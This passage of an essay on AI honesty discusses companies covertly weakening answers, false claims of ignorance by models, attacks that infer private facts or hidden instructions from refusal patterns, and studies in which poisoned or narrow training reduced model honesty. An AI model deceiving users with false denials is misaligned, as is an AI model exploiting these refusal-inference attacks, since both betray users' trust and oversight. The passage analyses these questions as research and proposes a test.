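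Medical trials are an example of adequate advance disclosure. Participants agree beforehand that they may get a placebo and that nobody will tell them which treatment they are on. A company could likewise be honest by telling every customer on the sign-up page that it weakens some answers on a named subject and won't say which ones. Customers would then probably, and rightly, stop relying on the product for that subject.

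Public documents are more useful for holding companies to account. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, told Lawfare that Anthropic publishes it partly for transparency and aims not to train anything into the model that goes against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also argues that AI needs a clear public framework for how it should behave. Outsiders can use these documents to notice when a company departs from its own standards, as many did with Fable 5.

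A user can't learn from a statement of aims what happened to the reply on the screen. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Attackers and private facts

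The objection that telling users about a replacement helps attackers is about whether deceiving users is justified, not whether they are deceived. A company that relies on this objection has to show that secrecy prevents enough harm to justify the deception.

In one case in OpenAI's 2025 rules, someone describes combining three chemicals in a particular order and asks whether the model knows of any application, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon. If the model refuses only when a recipe is real, the refusal confirms it. OpenAI therefore wants the model to reply that it isn't aware of any such application, and to guess what each step does. The company expects such cases to be extremely rare.

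The reply could endanger someone who asks innocently, such as a laboratory assistant who found the same steps in an old notebook and might take it as reassurance. A model could avoid both problems by declining to identify any unexplained mixing procedure, dangerous or not, though it would then refuse some harmless questions. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 was much harder to justify, because it applied to people who openly asked for help with their work, and a refusal would have told them little except that the subject was restricted.

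A refusal can give away private facts in the same way. Suppose the chatbot answers "no" to wrong guesses about where Driessen grew up and declines to comment on the right one. A user who gets a "no" for Ghent and "I can't discuss that" for Bruges can tell that Driessen grew up in Bruges. Even with 1,024 possible towns, ten questions that each rule out half of the remaining towns would leave only one. OpenAI describes a similar attack on confidential instructions, in which the attacker guesses one word at a time and watches for refusals.

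The company can prevent this without lying. The chatbot can decline every question about Driessen's home town, even when the user guesses wrong, so that users can't infer the town from a refusal.

Sometimes a model can withhold a fact without saying so, because nobody is relying on it for a complete account. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from the new Model Spec. A user has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant, and now wants a message asking her colleagues to change the restaurant. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy. Her colleagues don't learn her reason, but the message doesn't imply a false one. If ChatGPT added that she had developed a shellfish allergy, it would be deceiving them.

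### Wrongdoers and the truth

Perhaps some people have no claim to a true answer. Immanuel Kant imagined a thief who grabs a man by the throat and demands to know where he keeps his money. Kant thought that a victim who answers "I have no money" isn't lying, because the thief knows he has no right to the truth. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan agree that the victim isn't lying, but for a different reason. In their view, a person asserts something only if they believe the listener is justified in taking it as sincere, and the thief isn't. Fried, however, thinks the victim can be lying.

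Even if Kant is right, most chatbot users are unlike his thief. The victim can see who is robbing him, but a safety classifier only estimates who might be dangerous, and when attacks are rare, most people who receive decoy answers may be innocent. The thief also has good reason to expect evasion, while a user who doesn't know the system has flagged them is justified in taking the reply as sincere. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, that justification is what makes a false reply a breach of trust.

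The objection is strongest when someone has clearly announced a plan to hurt another person. But the model can simply refuse then. A false answer is worth considering only if refusing would help the attacker, as with the chemical recipe.

### Whether trained denials spread

Training a model to deny knowledge that it has might also make it less honest about other things. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which measures trained denial in 115 AI models, cites an experiment in which GPT-4o began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects after being trained only to write insecure code. If narrow training can change a model so broadly, a model that learns to misreport its inner states may become less reliable in all its reports about itself. The paper infers this from earlier work and does not measure it.

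The closest measurements are in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), though it didn't test false claims of ignorance in particular. Researchers mixed misaligned examples into otherwise normal training data. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was 25% lower than the original model's and over 30% lower than that of a copy trained on the normal data alone. The model's other abilities did not decline systematically, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the change. But the rate of deception, measured separately, did not clearly rise until misaligned examples made up about 30% of the data.

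Ordinary training can cause a similar problem. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that further training on sample answers often makes models invent replies to questions they can't answer, when they would previously have admitted uncertainty. The researchers could still tell from such a model's internal activity whether it knew the answer to a question, and they restored much of its honesty by adjusting selected neurons. So if a model becomes less candid after being trained to deny knowledge, the cause may be the extra training rather than the denials. In the Qwen experiment, however, the copy trained on normal data evidently scored higher than the original, so ordinary training doesn't always have this effect.

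The Llama model that stopped refusing harmful requests after "I don't know" training suggests that such training can spill over into other behaviour, but refusing harmful requests isn't a measure of honesty. No published study appears to have tested directly whether false denials spread. Researchers could do so by training three copies of a model on the same number of examples:

- One copy would learn to say "I don't know" about facts it has.
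- Another would learn to say it about facts it lacks.
- The last would learn to say "I won't discuss that" about facts it has.

If only the copy trained on false denials became less honest about unrelated subjects, the denials would be the likely cause. Until someone tests this, a developer can easily avoid the risk by training the model to say "I won't discuss that."
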